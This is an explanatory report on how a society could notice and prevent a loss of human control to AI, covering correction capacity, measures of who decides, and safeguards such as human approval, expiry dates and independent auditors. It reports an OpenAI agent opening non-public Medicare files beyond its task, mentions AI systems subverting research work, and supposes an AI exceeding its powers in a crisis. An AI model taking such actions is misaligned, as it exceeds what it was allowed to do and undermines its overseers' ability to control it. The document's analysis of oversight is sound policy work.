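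Limits on power also tend to loosen. Legislatures might give a successful AI more to do, or it might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. Its role might also grow because problems are connected. An AI that checked emissions would need data from power stations, and might then seem the obvious choice to set their quotas. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days, but he had to go on living among Romans who could punish him if he kept power.

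Rost suggests confining any such AI to areas where people can judge the results for themselves. A city could let one run its traffic lights, because commuters would notice within a week if their journeys took longer. Letting one set the pension age would be much riskier, because nobody would know for thirty years whether it had chosen well, and even then people would disagree about what choosing well meant.

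## How could a society tell that it is losing control, and what would prevent it?

Few losses of control are as easy to see as the performance of a traffic system, which commuters can judge by their own journeys. A service can get faster and cheaper in the same years that its last experienced staff retire. To notice a loss of control in time, a society has to measure something besides how well its AI systems work.

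### Correction and exit

Kim Phuc Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* sets out five conditions for what it calls collective learning capacity. Institutions have to:

- recognise relevant knowledge and keep it;
- pass it on to other institutions;
- protect people who challenge a decision, and take the challenge seriously;
- give somebody the authority to order a correction;
- keep a workable alternative.

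Tran uses "authoritative corrigibility" to mean that good evidence of a fault can reach a body able to change what happens. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to the responsible body, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to act. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control the contract doesn't meet these requirements. "Retained option value" means that an institution can still change course after committing itself, for example by switching supplier or going back to an older method.

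A hospital can have formal oversight of an AI system without the practical ability to replace it, or the reverse. In an example from Tran, one hospital's oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to keep the service going without it. Another hospital could easily switch to a different system, but nobody there has to consider complaints.

A hospital that has moved its records to another system as a test has good evidence that it could leave its vendor. A list of other vendors or a right to end the contract is much weaker evidence. Even a real change of vendor does little to show that the hospital has learned anything, because it may just have found a lower price.

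Tran then examined data from three international bodies. The OECD scores 38 countries on AI research, infrastructure, skills, policy and international cooperation. The United States scores 0.73 for research, about twice the median. On the IMF's 2023 AI readiness index, the United States scores 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64. The World Bank's measures include counts of researchers, patents and broadband connections. None of these figures measures whether anyone corrected a faulty system or could have stopped using it, so a country could rank first on all of them even if none of its hospitals could leave their suppliers.

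A simple equation in the review explains why counting resources isn't enough. If *C* is the capability an institution retains, then

d*C*/d*t* = *χI* − *D*

where *I* is the rate at which new capability becomes available, *χ* is the share the institution keeps, and *D* is the rate of loss. Suppose two ministries each train 20 people a year to evaluate AI systems, and each loses 12 evaluators a year. If 80% of the trainees at one ministry go on to do the work, it gains four evaluators a year. If only half do at the other, it loses two. Their training budgets would look identical.

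Tran doesn't estimate these quantities for any country, and chose the 72 references by judgement without keeping a full record of the search. The finding is solid for the three sets of indicators, but a national audit office may hold better records.

### Measuring who decides

There is no widely accepted measure of a society's loss of control, according to Moon and Boudreaux (2026) in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They propose tracking "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. Researchers would record how many such groups there are, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

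Suppose five officials decide planning applications by majority vote, so any three can decide a case. The council then adopts an AI system whose recommendation stands unless four officials object. Any two officials can now uphold a recommendation against the other three. If three officials approve everything the system recommends, the system alone decides every case, even though the written rules haven't changed again. To detect this, researchers would need records of recommendations, votes and overrides as well as the rules. They would also need to know which options the system left out, because Moon and Boudreaux count control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose power.

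The process ends when one small group is decisive on everything, which would also describe a human dictatorship.

Counting how much people use AI is easier but less informative. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such counts don't show whether a use empowers or disempowers people. Programmers who let AI write all their code, for example, may be getting more of what they want. The post also suggests giving human overseers some cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Airports already test their staff this way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. An agency would need a stock of cases with known answers. If a reviewer approved 45 out of 50 planted errors, her approval of other cases would be very weak evidence that they were sound. A commenter adds that an institution may correctly identify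 a failure and still not respond, for instance because it fears liability. Planting errors would probably not reveal this problem.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured disempowerment in individuals by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come away with false beliefs, adopt values that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships. Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, so satisfaction scores would be a poor warning sign.

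This kind of study needs chat records that only the developer holds, and two of this study's four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Such studies also can't detect what happens to institutions. For example, everyone in a country could get good personal advice from a chatbot while their parliament lost control of the tax system.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of AI developers' research spending goes on capital, how their researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the work. To check these measures, outsiders would need the companies' accounts, staff surveys and incident logs. Some companies already publish figures on automation, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), they have not proposed thresholds at which these figures would trigger limits.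 For example, Anthropic can report how much of its AI research Claude leads, but nobody has said what share would be too high.

### The Medicare portal

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, partly from documents that a minister released in November.

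| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* dates the access to 18 June, which adds a day to the delay. It also reports that OpenAI emailed a public inbox, which attracts hoaxes and which staff checked only once a day.

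The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in detecting and disclosing the access is more worrying. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agency noticed the access on its own, and OpenAI found it only because the company was reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

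A better-run inbox would have saved at most nine of the 92 days. European law gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, and a similar rule for AI incidents would have saved at least 26 days. Neither change would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. The agency would have needed its own monitoring to do that, or OpenAI would have needed to check its agents' work much sooner.

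### Eight safeguards

Noticing a problem is useful only if people can still do something about it. These safeguards protect different parts of that ability.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorisation of irreversible decisions | Binding decisions | Delay, and staff who understand the cases |
| Expiry dates on delegated powers | Collective goal-setting | Legislators' time, and uncertainty for suppliers |
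| Rehearsed operation without AI | Critical resources and binding decisions | Training, and slower service during exercises |
| Several suppliers and portable data | Critical resources | Duplicate contracts and regular tests |
| Public compute | Critical resources | Large sums for chips that soon become outdated |
| Independent auditors | Binding decisions, by helping people notice faults | Fees, and access to company secrets |
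| Citizens' assemblies with power to decide | Collective goal-setting | Months of work by members and staff |
| Taxes and shared ownership | All three, by giving governments a reason to listen | More expensive AI, and perhaps less investment |

### Human approval

The US military doesn't allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Banks apply the same principle by requiring a second or third employee to approve large payments. The equivalent for AI is to let a system recommend an irreversible step, such as emptying a reservoir, but require a person to order it.

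In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon almost $900 million instead of just the interest they were due, because all three people who approved the payment had misunderstood the settings on the payment screen. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can make human approvers just as ineffective.

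Competition makes this worse by reducing the time for each decision. A general who takes ten minutes to approve a strike is at a disadvantage against one who takes ten seconds, and as they speed up to compete, neither may be checking much. Human approval works best for decisions that are rare and can wait.

### Expiry dates

The Bill of Rights of 1689 bars the Crown from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament still gives that consent for a limited time. The law on military discipline lapses unless both Houses renew it every year and pass a new Act every five years. A legislature could authorise an AI system to assess taxes on the same terms, so that the system's supporters would have to win a vote to keep it.

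Renewal can become routine. The US Congress set an expiry date for 16 of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A government that feared falling behind other countries would have a similar reason to renew its AI systems without much debate. Suppliers will also offer lower prices for longer contracts. And if the legislature has no alternative to a system on the expiry date, it has to renew that system even if it has doubts about it.

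### Practising without the machine

Airline pilots practise handling emergencies in a simulator at least once a year. American rules require nuclear reactor operators to pass an operating test every year. An agency could similarly switch off its AI system for a week and have staff do the most urgent work by hand.

The exercises have to cover judgement as well as routine. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. Their hand-flying was still mostly good, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the usual map display, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Caseworkers might likewise remember how to fill in the form but be slow to spot a claim that doesn't make sense.

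Sienicki and Sienicki point out that fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions make it easier to switch a system off. Airlines compete on price but don't save money by skipping simulator sessions, because regulators ground pilots who miss them. Nobody yet requires benefits offices or ports to practise switching to their fallback systems, so a port that does so pays for exercises that its rivals can skip.

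### More than one supplier

An agency with two suppliers can move its work to one if the other fails or raises its price. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch, and from January 2027 they can't charge for switching. The agency still has to test the move, for the reasons Tran gives.

Two suppliers help less if their systems make the same mistakes. Airbus built the A320 with two kinds of flight-control computer, using different processors and software from separate teams. But separate teams' faults aren't always independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program in 1986, the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in language models in 2025. When two models both got a question wrong in one set of tests, they gave the same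 wrong answer 60% of the time.

Competition between suppliers helps while there are several good ones. If one pulls ahead, an agency can keep its second supplier only by paying for a system it likes less. An auditor looking for waste would probably recommend cancelling the second contract.

### Public compute

Public compute means AI computers that belong to a government or a public university. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It opened fully in 2025. That year, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Anyone can inspect its training data and weights.

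Neither project can compete with the leading companies. By the time Isambard-AI opened, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site. Public machines are therefore more useful as a reserve that essential services could use to run published models if a supplier withdrew. This reserve would still rely on imported chips.

Tran would allocate public computing power by scientific merit, public purpose and the needs of small firms. Tran would also require that users be able to move their work elsewhere, and would publish how much of the capacity they use. Hospitals and town councils would also need engineers to use the computing power, or the benefit would go mainly to institutions that already had such engineers.

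### Auditors who can say no

Auditors are more likely to report faults if the company they audit can't choose or dismiss them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Their experiment assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

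The US aviation regulator handed over too much of its own work when it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Boeing had been hurrying to match a new Airbus, and 346 people died in two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The companies that signed the White House Accord can choose their own auditors, much like the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove their incentive to please the companies they audit. The auditors would still need the skills to examine a frontier model, and most people with those skills can earn more at the company that built it.

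### Assemblies with power

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, to hear evidence and make recommendations. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should help decide what AI is for and which risks are acceptable, and warns that participation without real power becomes a token gesture. It uses the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation, whose eight rungs rise from manipulation to citizen control, and argues that AI developers mostly stop at informing or consulting people.

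President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention, which had 150 members, "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them. British Columbia had given its citizens' assembly more power in 2004 by promising in advance to hold a referendum on any new voting system it proposed. The assembly's 160 members worked for most of a year, at a cost of about C$5.5 million. Their proposal won 57.7% of the vote, short of the 60% the government had required.

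No country seems to have let an assembly make a final national decision on AI. An assembly can take a year, and a company might release several models before the members vote. If they voted for strict limits, their government could still fear losing investment to a country without them. An assembly therefore works better for settling lasting questions, such as which decisions should stay with people, than for setting rules about a particular model.

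### Keeping governments dependent on people

AI could reduce a government's need for its citizens by shrinking the income it can tax. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a state can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much the taxable labour base responds to taxes. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 90%, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP to just under 10%.

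To replace some of this revenue, Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. At a 10% rate, a company that charged a consumer $1 for tokens would owe ten cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres abroad. Cloud companies would check the token counts. If they couldn't, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved the first two steps, so for now every audit would need access to the model itself.

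A company could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own machines. The United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services and might do the same over this one, so Irwin and colleagues want countries to act as a group.

The tax would give a government some reason to keep consumers able to buy things. But this dependence is weak, because if people lived on state payments, the government would partly be taxing money it had just given them.

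Shared ownership has a similar problem. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that it depended on the annual budget like other spending. A government could also cut payments from a national AI fund, and the fund would give it income that didn't depend on anyone's work. Shares in citizens' own names would leave more power with the public, at least until people sold them.

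### Two agencies and one supplier

Suppose a northern and a southern agency buy the same AI system to decide unemployment claims. Each agency receives 10,000 claims a week, and an officer working by hand can decide 50 in that time.

The northern legislature allows the system to decide claims for three years at a time. The agency keeps 60 trained officers, who run the whole service by hand for one week a year and handle appeals for most of the rest. In the first exercise they couldn't open half the files, because only the supplier's software could read them. Before renewing the system's powers, the legislature required the agency to be able to export its records, and the agency now tests this every year. In the south, the system's powers have no expiry date, and the agency runs no exercise and has kept ten officers.

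In the fifth year, an investor buys the supplier and gives both agencies four weeks' notice that it is leaving the public sector.

| | Northern agency | Southern agency |
|---|---|---|
| Claims officers can decide each week | 3,000 | 500 |
| Weeks from notice to a working replacement | 12 | 26 |
| Weeks without any system | 8 | 22 |
| Undecided claims by the end | 56,000 | 209,000 |

The southern agency takes longer because it has never moved its records and has almost nobody who can test a new system. It could recruit, but new officers need six months' training and would finish at about the time the replacement arrived.

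Neither agency copes well, but if a quarter of claimants have no other income, the northern agency can decide all 2,500 of their claims in the week they arrive, while the southern agency can decide only a fifth of them. The southern agency will therefore probably accept when the supplier offers to stay another year at three times the price, provided that auditors stop testing its system. The northern agency can refuse and still decide the claims of people with no other income.

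Most of this advantage comes from the officers and the exported records. The expiry date alone would not have helped on the day the supplier left, but it had given the legislature a reason to ask about the records two years earlier.

The northern agency pays about £2.5 million a year for these precautions, assuming that each of its 50 extra officers costs £45,000 and the exercise costs £250,000. If a supplier has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the precautions must prevent at least £50 million of harm when it leaves to be worth the money. This is about £330 for each of the 153,000 claims they keep out of the backlog, and several weeks without rent money probably costs a claimant more. If the chance is only 1%, they must prevent about £1,600 of harm per claim, and the case for them is much less clear.

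Until the supplier left, the southern agency decided every claim more cheaply than the northern agency and just as fast. A treasury comparing the two in those years would have told the northern agency to copy the southern one.
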